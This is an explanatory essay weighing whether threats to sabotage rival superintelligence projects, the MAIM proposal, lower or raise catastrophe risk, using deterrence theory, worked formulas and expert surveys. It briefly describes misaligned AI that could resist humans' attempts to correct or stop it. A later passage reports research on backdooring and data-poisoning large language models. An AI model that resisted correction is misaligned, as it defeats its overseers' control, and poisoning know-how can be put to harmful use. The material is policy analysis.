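# Do threats to sabotage a rival's AI project lower or raise the risk of AI catastrophe?

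## What sabotage threats are and why their effect is disputed

A sabotage threat is a state's open or implied warning that it will disrupt a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project by covert, cyber or military means. Such threats became a subject of debate because of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies intend to, and a government that expects a rival to build it first may prefer to stop the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence with preventive sabotage.

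Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Critics responded within weeks. Many people on both sides believe superintelligence could lead to catastrophe, but they disagree about whether threatening those who try to build it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

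### How a superintelligence project could go wrong

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals line by line, then test how the systems behave. A system can pass these tests despite having learnt something its developers never meant to teach. The result is called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. People can notice and repair this fault in a weak system, but a system that outperforms its makers at planning, programming and persuasion might prevent the repair. This would be a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop the system. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

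Much of the worry is about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. This could lead to superintelligence quickly. Today, human researchers still direct the AI tools that help them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, and whose owner then makes ten thousand copies of it. They point out that even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

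Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They call recursion the most plausible path to dominance, because a country with a lead of only months could use it to pull far ahead of every other country. They also consider it a plausible path to losing control, because human oversight would be minimal when capabilities were rising fastest.

### The MAIM proposal

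A rival that alone possesses superintelligence gains the power to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and endangers them all if it loses control. Either way, other governments have reason to fear for their survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these governments will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that began a recursion would also alarm its own allies, who would share the consequences if it lost control of the AI.

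A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project also needs the means to do so, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these projects are currently vulnerable. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres that are hard to hide or bury. Security at most AI companies is weak. The supply chains for the best chips have few links, and a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could harden their projects against espionage and attack with stronger security or buried sites, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take so much time and effort in the near term that the developer would lose its competitive edge.

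Sabotage varies widely in severity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of responses that a state climbs as its alarm grows. The ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on facilities, and then wider hostilities. The lower rungs let a state show displeasure, and readiness to go further, without starting a war.

Left alone, a contest of this kind could easily run out of hand, so the paper proposes measures to steady it:

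- Governments should agree in advance on what the rungs of the ladder mean, and each should know that the others are ready to use them, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a general attack.
- States should build up means of disruption short of physical force, and should site large data centres away from cities, so that an attack, if one came, would kill fewer people.
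- They should learn to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that merely runs consumer services. The threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections for this purpose, and AI systems might one day carry out part of the inspection without exposing commercial secrets.
- They should keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, whom no ladder would restrain.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening that others would read as a drastic escalation. This is an unusual thing to ask of a defender, but MAIM depends on each side's projects staying visible and open to attack. A developer that makes itself safe from sabotage weakens the regime even if it has no aggressive aim.

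The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another because each could devastate the other in return. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the likeness is loose. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project before the feared event, whenever it judges the project to be an imminent threat. They compare such sabotage to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. MAD has also held for decades, while MAIM is meant only to put off destabilising development "for some years", until states can move to a regime that they can verify. Its success therefore depends on whether it delays that development and on what people do with the delay.

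### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* both forecasts how states will behave and advises them on how they should, and readers have emphasized different parts. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the paper as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, treats MAIM as a proposed regime in which the United States and China limit dangerous development at home and threaten sabotage to make each other do the same. MAIM's advocates have encouraged both readings. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the default, the strategic situation the great powers are already in, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described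 the paper's wider strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competition as something policymakers "must put into action".

To manage the threat of sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an agreed escalation ladder, inspections and talks about limits. In a set of questions and answers at the end of the paper, they deny that they are urging governments to strike data centres. They want governments to control a dynamic that, in their view, will exist with or without their advice.

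Much depends on whether the forecast is right. If states will threaten sabotage anyway, MAIM should be compared with an unmanaged contest of espionage and sudden attacks, and almost any rules would improve on that. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this comparison when they reply that objections about poor intelligence and premature attacks are really objections to the race to superintelligence. If states would otherwise leave one another's projects alone, a campaign to make them threaten sabotage creates new dangers, and its advocates are responsible for all of them.

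The case for the forecast rests mainly on incentives and institutions. Critics have asked whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, that military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt foreign technology, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This makes preparation likely, but using those preparations against a nuclear power over a research project is a much larger step, and routine planning is poor evidence that a government would take it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence does not yet widely count as a grave escalation. They expect opinion to shift as officials grasp the stakes. That may well happen, but the strong form of the forecast depends on a change that has not yet occurred.

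People also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues call threats against superintelligence projects unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid is self-defence.

### How a threat differs from an attack

A threat to sabotage an AI project can change how the people behind it act for years, by changing what they expect, without damaging the project. A state may also sabotage a rival secretly and without warning, though the victim will probably then fear another attack. When a threat fails, the state that made it must carry it out or lose credibility, so the effects of a policy of threats include the effects of the attacks that follow when threats are ignored.

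Threats deter in two ways, which Litwak (2016) distinguishes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* by what they act on. Deterrence by punishment works on a rival's intentions. The rival could still do the forbidden thing, but expects to lose more than it would gain. Deterrence by denial works on the rival's capabilities, either by keeping it from getting the necessary means or by using defences that make those means useless. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, illustrates denial with a car that has an anti-theft device. The owner threatens nobody, but a thief who expects to fail looks for an easier car to steal.

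MAIM works largely by denial, although its name is borrowed from nuclear punishment. The threatened state learns that its project will not succeed. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja think the victim need not know who attacked it, since the project loses the same amount of work whoever is responsible. The higher rungs of the ladder add punishment, because a physical attack on a country's territory kills people and damages its prestige as well as its project. The distinction matters for delay because denial can slow a rival that ignores every warning, provided the sabotage works, while punishment slows only a rival that takes the warning seriously.

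### Precise threats and threats that leave something to chance

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, and the target knows it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why this makes vague warnings weak. A government that says it may act admits that it may not, so its opponent may guess that it will back down to avoid the harm to itself. The standard remedy is commitment, in which the government names the forbidden act and arranges matters so that it could hardly avoid responding. American troops in Western Europe served this purpose during the Cold War, as a trip wire that would draw the United States into any war there.

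In the debate about AI, a forbidden act or capability is called a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation without human researchers, as a usable red line. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems doing this.

Schelling also described a kind of threat that needs no firm commitment, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is not wholly up to the threatener. Two governments in a crisis may both want to avoid war and still stumble into it through a false alarm, a panicking officer, a misread message or an ally acting on its own. A state that deliberately enters such a crisis exposes its opponent to a risk that neither fully controls, so the opponent has reason to back down even if it is sure that nobody on the other side would calmly choose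 war. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of this risk. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope rather than the usual cliff edge, from which one can look down and decide whether to jump. On the slope, the footing gets worse with each step, and two people roped together cannot tell exactly when they will slide.

He also worked out how large the risk should be, and the algebra is simple. Let the target gain 1 if it goes ahead and nothing happens, lose X if the threatener's punishment falls on it, and get 0 if it holds back. Let the threatener gain 1 if the target holds back, get 0 if the target goes ahead unpunished, and lose Y if the punishment takes place. Write π for the probability that defiance brings punishment. The target does better to hold back when

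(1 − π) − πX < 0, that is, when π > 1/(1 + X).

The machinery may also go off against a target that has complied, as a watchdog ready to bite trespassers may bite passers-by. Schelling takes the chance of this to be proportional to π and writes it aπ. The threat is then worth making only if

(1 − aπ) − aπY > 0, that is, if π < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

So the risk has to lie between 1/(1 + *X*) and 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*)). If *X* is 9, *Y* is 4 and *a* is one half, any probability between 10 and 40 per cent works. If *Y*, the threatener's loss from the punishment, is 19 instead of 4, the upper limit falls to 10 per cent, the same as the lower limit, and no risk is both large enough to deter and small enough to be worth running. Applied to sabotage, *a* is how readily a state would sabotage a rival that had respected the red line. In these terms, the measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* for telling dangerous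 projects from harmless ones are attempts to make *a* small.

Schelling makes two further points that matter for AI. First, such a threat can exist even if nobody knows they are making it, because the danger comes from the situation. A laboratory that knows what foreign intelligence services can do may therefore respond to a sabotage threat that no government has stated. Second, making an opponent stop something is harder than keeping the opponent from starting it. The threatener often has to begin inflicting the harm, or running the shared risk, and continue until the opponent gives way. Several states already have large AI programmes, so some of the pressure on MAIM's ladder would be meant to make a state stop something it had already started. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to serve as a message if words have failed, so sending that message would do some damage.

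They also defend vagueness about where the red line is. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Schelling's argument supports this only in part, because uncertainty frightens an opponent when events might escape everyone's control, but a threat can look like a bluff when the uncertainty is about a government's will to act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits and reject "AGI", artificial general intelligence, because the term means too little to serve as a threshold for a threat. Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that threats without a clear red line would deter at all.

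### The slowing effect and the safety cost

The slowing effect is how much the threat reduces the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system in a given period. A rival may give up its project or choose a less provocative method. If it carries on, it must divert money and talent from research to protecting the project from sabotage, and sabotage may also set it back. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to slow even a rival that is determined to race, which is why they say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence.

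The threat can also raise the chance that a system, if somebody builds it, causes a catastrophe by accident or misalignment. A developer that fears an attack may hurry, hide its work from outsiders who could have spotted a fault, or carry on with a damaged system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar pressure when they argue against an arms race, in which officials who cannot bear to fall behind a rival might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. They do not present this as a drawback of MAIM, but an official who fears that rivals will soon destroy the project has a similar reason to accept such a risk.

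People can accept that both effects are real and still disagree about MAIM, because they disagree about the net effect. A threat could make a dangerous system considerably less likely and still raise the overall risk, if the system that did emerge were built recklessly enough. The break-even point is the loss of safety at which the two effects cancel. Hendrycks and Khoja dispute even the direction of the second effect. They think a threat that singles out recursion would push a rival towards safer ways of working. This would happen only if the rival believed that safer work would be left alone, and did not conclude that working the dangerous way, quickly and in secret, was its best chance of finishing before the sabotage began.

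## How to weigh a slower rival against a less careful one

The simple formula below shows how much danger a threat can add before it does more harm than good. It is an original illustration, not taken from MAIM's advocates or critics. Its numbers are invented, and it treats the rival as a single project.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds a dangerous system in some period, such as the next ten years. Let *r* be the chance that the system causes a catastrophe if the rival does build it. Without a threat, the risk of catastrophe is *q* × *r*. A threat cuts *q* by a fraction *d*, the slowing effect, and raises *r* by a fraction *h*, the safety cost. The risk becomes

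q(1 − d) × r(1 + h).

This is smaller than *qr* only if (1 − d)(1 + h) is less than 1, which means that

h < d/(1 − d).

The break-even point is therefore *h* = *d*/(1 − *d*). Both *d* and *h* are proportional changes, not percentage points, so a *d* of 0.3 lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.35, not to 0.2.

Suppose the rival has an even chance of building the system, and the system would have a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. Then *q* is 0.5, *r* is 0.2 and the risk is 0.10. A threat with a *d* of 0.3 lowers *q* to 0.35. If *h* is also 0.3, *r* rises to 0.26 and the risk falls to 0.091. If *h* is 0.5, *r* rises to 0.30 and the risk rises to 0.105, even though the threat cut the rival's chance of finishing by 30%. The risk stays the same when *h* is about 0.43. Nobody can measure *h* finely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5, so we cannot use the formula to determine whether a threat of this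 strength raises or lowers the risk.

It is more useful for very weak and very strong threats:

| Slowing effect (*d*) | Break-even safety cost (*h*) | Highest *r* the threat can cause without raising the risk, if *r* was 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

A threat can lower the risk of catastrophe even if it raises *r* by a somewhat larger proportion than it cuts the rival's chance of success, because the extra danger matters only if the rival still finishes. For a weak threat the margin is tiny. If sabotage makes the rival a tenth less likely to succeed, a rise in *r* from 20 to 23 per cent is enough to make the threat harmful. If it halves the rival's chances, *r* can double before the threat does net harm. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat aimed at recursion would push developers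 towards safer methods, *h* is negative and any slowing is a gain.

### When catastrophe is already likely

The break-even formula puts no limit on *h*, but *r* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. This matters to anyone who thinks that superintelligence would probably go wrong even in careful hands. If *r* is 0.8, a threat can raise it by at most a quarter, so any *d* above 0.2 lowers the overall risk. With *q* at 0.5, the risk without a threat is 0.40. A threat with a *d* of 0.3 reduces it to 0.35, even if the project would then be certain to end in catastrophe if it finished.

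A threat lowers the risk, whatever it does to safety, if *d* is greater than 1 − *r*. People who already think misalignment is likely should therefore worry less about a threat making the rival less careful, because they believe there is little safety to lose. Someone who puts *r* at 0.2 has that guarantee only if the threat cuts the rival's chances by more than 80 per cent. For any weaker threat, they have to estimate how much more dangerous the rival's work would become.

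The result also holds if haste adds a fixed amount to the danger, say five percentage points, instead of multiplying it. For someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent without haste, haste doubles it, so a threat has to halve the rival's chance of finishing to break even. The threat has to cut that chance by a fifth if the starting danger is 20 per cent, and by about 6 per cent if it is 80 per cent.

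Optimists also have less to gain from a threat. If *r* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5, even a threat certain to stop the project would remove only half a percentage point of risk. The other dangers of making threats weigh heavily against a gain that small.

### Adding the risk of war

The most serious of these dangers is war. Let *w* be the extra chance, because of the threat, of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. The risk is then

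q(1 − d) × r(1 + h) + w.

In the favourable example above, the threat lowered the risk from 0.10 to 0.091. In that case, the threat helps only if it adds less than 0.9 percentage points of risk from war. One extra percentage point would raise the total to 0.101, which is higher than the risk without the threat.

Only the extra chance of war counts toward *w*. If states would sabotage one another's projects anyway, as Hendrycks and colleagues forecast, agreed rules for sabotage could even make *w* negative by making war less likely.

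The size of *w* also depends on how one compares the two disasters. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be half as bad as losing control of a superintelligence can accept 1.8 points of extra war risk in the example instead of 0.9. A pessimist about alignment can also accept more. With *r* at 0.8, *q* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.3, the threat leaves a five-point margin for extra war risk even if it does the worst possible damage to safety.

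### Delaney's three scenarios

Delaney compares whole futures instead of adding up risks. He takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that might sabotage it, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. He then describes three outcomes:

- Sabotage escalates into a war between the United States and China, and the war goes nuclear. How bad this is depends on how bad nuclear war would be, including a possible nuclear winter, and especially on what it would do to humanity's long-term future.
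- Sabotage succeeds, and the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown. The value of this outcome is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share.
- China does not sabotage, and the United States races to superintelligence alone. The value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

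Solving alignment here means finding out how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its developers intend. Delaney puts no numbers on these outcomes and says that reasonable people could rank them differently. In an invented example, an aligned future under American dominance scores 1, while nuclear war and a misaligned superintelligence both score 0. An optimist might give alignment an 80 per cent chance in a race and a 90 per cent chance after a slowdown. If the optimist values a shared future as highly as an American one, sabotage is worth it only if its chance of escalating to nuclear war is below about 11 per cent. With the same values, a pessimist who thinks the slowdown would raise the chance of alignment from 20 to 60 per cent would accept a chance of nuclear war of up to about 67 per cent.

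The value of a shared future can matter as much as the risk of war. Suppose both people score it at 0.8 instead of 1. The optimist now prefers the race even if sabotage carries no risk of war, because sabotage scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is less than the race's 0.8. The pessimist still prefers sabotage as long as the chance of nuclear war stays below 58 per cent. The answer also depends on how bad war would be. If the optimist scores a shared future at 1 but a world after nuclear war at 0.5, perhaps because humanity would survive and recover, the acceptable chance of war rises from 11 to 25 per cent.

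Most of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the extra time would help with alignment. Delaney similarly argues that if alignment is nearly impossible without a major pause, forcing the United States to slow down is imperative, even if that means some physical strikes. But if sabotage makes a terrible enough nuclear winter likely enough, Delaney puts avoiding escalation first.

These preferences lead to opposite advice about data centres. Delaney suggests that people who prefer sabotage to an American race should want data centres to be in remote places and below the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is happening there and disrupt it without killing many people. People who prefer the race should want the United States to harden its data centres early and commit itself to severe retaliation. He also lists measures that make sense on either view, such as research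 into alignment and into verifying agreements.

None of the three outcomes in Delaney's comparison includes the harm to safety. When sabotage succeeds there, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, and the developers use the time well. A reader who commented on Delaney's essay instead expects low-level sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Training would then become cheap enough to hide, or defences too good to break, and a project would finish quickly, probably in secret and under great pressure. Delaney says that his scenarios leave out less extreme possibilities, including continued racing without a war. *h* matters most in the kind of race this reader describes, which could easily be worse than a race without sabotage.

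### How likely experts think catastrophe is

Few published estimates are of *r* itself. Surveys usually ask for the overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system. Dividing that chance by *q* gives *r*. For example, someone who puts the overall chance at 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system at 50 per cent, must put *r* at 20 per cent. A person's value of *r* must therefore be at least as high as their overall estimate, provided that the catastrophe they fear would come from such a system.

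The closest match to *r* is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts to suppose that AI progress would be rapid and that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance by 2050, and a 10 per cent chance by 2100, that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI remained only a capable assistant, the figures were 1 and 2 per cent. Read as values of *r*, the estimates for rapid progress are well below the 0.2 in the example.

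AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked about a broader outcome, either human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, reports a median estimate of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and a mean of about 18 per cent. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25 per cent. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Only about a tenth of the people it invited replied.

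*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 answers to this question in the 2023 survey. That is more than three times the median, so some researchers must have given far higher figures than most. Before the public event in the paper's title, held at Harvard University, the audience answered a nearly identical question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The paper says the audience's estimates were higher partly because these people had chosen to attend.

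Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

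Such interviews and posts are a poor guide to general opinion. Irving's interview was part of a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it recruited through its own contacts and overrepresented members of safety teams, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes. The big surveys err the other way, and AI Impacts believes that it heard from too few researchers at the leading companies, who may know the most about the newest systems.

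Argument has not done much to close the gap either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes an exercise in which 22 participants who disagreed about the danger worked together on their forecasts. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12 per cent.

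*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hendrycks, *Superintelligence Strategy*'s lead author, at more than 80 per cent. If that is his overall estimate, his *r* must be at least as high, and by the rule above he can favour any threat that cuts a rival's chances by more than a fifth, however careless the rival became. Someone who accepts the median of 10 per cent, and believes that somebody will almost certainly build a dangerous system, would have to estimate how careless the rival would become unless the threat cut its chances by more than 90 per cent.

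These numbers are comparable only if "catastrophe" means the same thing in each. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. It counted a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. Anyone who compared an *r* from that study with the risk of nuclear war could be treating a cyberattack that caused 100 billion dollars in losses as equivalent to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

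### Limits of the arithmetic

All the quantities are guesses, including those that come from surveys. Hinton has said that a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it". A forecaster who expects countries to race, spy on one another and perhaps attack has already allowed for some of the harm to safety, so adding *h* to that person's *r* counts that part twice.

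The quantities also depend on one another. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. A threat that slows a rival may therefore lower *r* as well as *q*, which would offset some or all of the harm to safety. But *d* and *h* probably rise together, since the sabotage that delays a project most also gives it the strongest reason to hide. If *h* is always one and a half times *d*, a threat lowers the risk only if it cuts the rival's chances by more than a third. A weaker threat raises the risk, because it frightens the rival into secrecy without delaying it for long.

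Finally, the formula covers only a fixed period. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM can postpone dangerous development, and Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent is for a delay of at least six months, not prevention. In the example with a *d* of 0.3, the threat cut the rival's chance of building the system in the period by 15 percentage points. If the threat only postponed the system in those cases, some risk remains. With *h* at 0.3, the threat lowers the total risk only if the postponed system has less than a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 20 per cent without the threat. If the delayed project is as rushed as the one that finished on time, the total risk is 0.13, which is higher than if nobody had made the threat.

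## How far sabotage threats can slow a rival

A sabotage threat can make a rival give up, disrupt its work if carried out, or make it spend resources on protection. Together these effects make up the slowing effect, *d*, which can matter even if each is weak. Suppose the threat has a 10 per cent chance of making the rival give up, sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a rival that carries on, and spending on protection cuts the remaining chance of success by a tenth. The rival then has 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent, of its original chance, so *d* is about 0.35.

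These invented figures overstate how much the threat would slow a rival, because the three effects partly offset one another. A project that has spent heavily on protection is harder to disrupt, and its owners learn from each attack which weakness to repair.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, asks whether the rival would hold back at all. Drawing on the literature on deterrence, especially Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, he lists seven conditions for a successful threat:

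1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatener can tell whether the rival has crossed it.
3. The threatener can explain clearly where it lies.
4. The rival believes that the threatener has the means to act.
5. The rival believes that the threatener has the will to act.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's leaders weigh costs and benefits when they decide.

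Abecassis illustrates the terms with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington does not say exactly what it would do, but everyone would recognise an invasion, and China cannot take the island by force without one. AI development has no such obvious event, and Abecassis considers this MAIM's biggest problem.

### Finding a red line

Hendrycks favours an intelligence recursion as the red line and expects one to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis objects that a recursion is the last possible moment to react. A company can use AI systems to write software without alarming anyone, then use the same systems to design their successors. The next step might be a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, and a foreign government would have little warning of any of it.

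Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, months to years pass between its start and superintelligence. Even months could be too short. If a recursion took six months and an intelligence agency needed two months to be sure of it, a government would have four months to go through the four steps of the ladder above espionage, with time at each for the rival to back down.

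It might also be hard to say when the recursion began. Each new model helps its developers a little more than the last, so progress speeds up gradually and no single month's gain looks worth a war. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces too small to justify a response.

Abecassis sees several obstacles to the threatener drawing the line earlier, at the abilities a system would need for a recursion. AI models improve broadly, so a company that only wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training, or with software that lets it work through long tasks. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, a difficulty Jason Ross Arnold examines in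 *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Inspections would help, but Abecassis calls it circular to seek them by threatening sabotage, because without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which its rival would probably resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with the spying and sabotage they can already do and add inspections later. That could work if espionage is good enough at the start, but it gives the rival a strong reason to improve its security before inspections begin.

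### Whether a vague red line is enough

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's advocates wrote that the United States "must make clear" which rival projects it would not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended vagueness, partly by citing the American warning about cyberattacks on infrastructure such as the power grid. They also point out that the law relies on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, one of the few areas that avoids them, is particularly fragile. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published the exact point at which NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

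These examples support the claim that vagueness can deter, but in all of them a government gives up little by staying away from the line, as when it leaves a foreign power grid alone. An AI developer that wants to keep well clear of a vague line has to give up work that earns money and that its competitors are still doing, so it will be tempted to continue until the other side acts. Vagueness may still slow a rival somewhat, since cautious officials will avoid the projects that look most provocative, but it is much less likely to stop the rival altogether.

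Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers large amounts of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments can watch factories and data centres far more easily than research. But a threat at that stage would have to hold back advanced AI altogether, including its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja want to let safer development continue, though they accept that inspections could support earlier lines if a line at recursion proved too late.

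### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The fourth condition is having the means to carry out the threat. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so the rival must expect its project to fail. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay it. Developers constantly measure a model's performance during training and save copies of it. If someone corrupted the process, the developers would probably notice, return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since then.

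Destroying the hardware by cyberattack is also difficult. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips come in several types and sit in buildings run by different companies, so Abecassis expects defenders to stop an attack before it reaches most of the chips, by switching off the power if necessary. Missiles and drones would also have trouble reaching most of the chips, and they are far harder to hide than a cyberattack. In the war games Abecassis knows of, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

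Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many smaller sites or put it underground. They contrast sabotage with a nuclear strike, which is almost certain to do terrible damage. A government that doubts its sabotage would work is less likely to threaten it, and a rival with the same doubts is less likely to give in.

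Some kinds of sabotage might do lasting damage without destroying anything. An attacker could plant a hidden instruction, or backdoor, in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. Delaney thinks this might stop the victim from trusting its own system with military work. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research that makes such an attack more plausible. The research found that corrupting a large language model, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, takes nearly the same number of poisoned examples however much data the developer uses, so larger training sets give little protection. But poisoning a model falls far short of ending the project, because a developer that found the fault could train another.

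### How long strikes on AI hardware would delay a country

One quantitative model estimates how long missile strikes would delay a country's progress toward superintelligence or a somewhat weaker system. It starts with an assumed amount of "effective compute" needed to train the system. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result with half the calculations doubles it. The model then projects when the United States or China would reach that amount with and without an attack, and the difference is the delay.

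The author takes the growth in computing power from a published forecast and divides it between countries using data on known data centres. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the author expects it to lose some access to foreign chips. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, so an attack that destroys hardware also slows software progress. The runs of the model differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the victim pools its remaining compute.

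| Attack | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| One wave of strikes that destroys 50 to 90 per cent of a country's compute | Very little delay |
| Strikes on chip factories and packaging plants only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less once powerful systems are close |
| Both together | Not much more peak delay, but the strikes stay effective for longer |
| Both, followed by the destruction of 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

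Large strikes on data centres achieve little because countries are adding computing power quickly. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it, but factories keep delivering new compute on schedule. After one year the country has 1.1 times its original stock instead of 2 times, and is about ten months behind. After two years it has 3.1 times instead of 4 times, and is only about four months behind.

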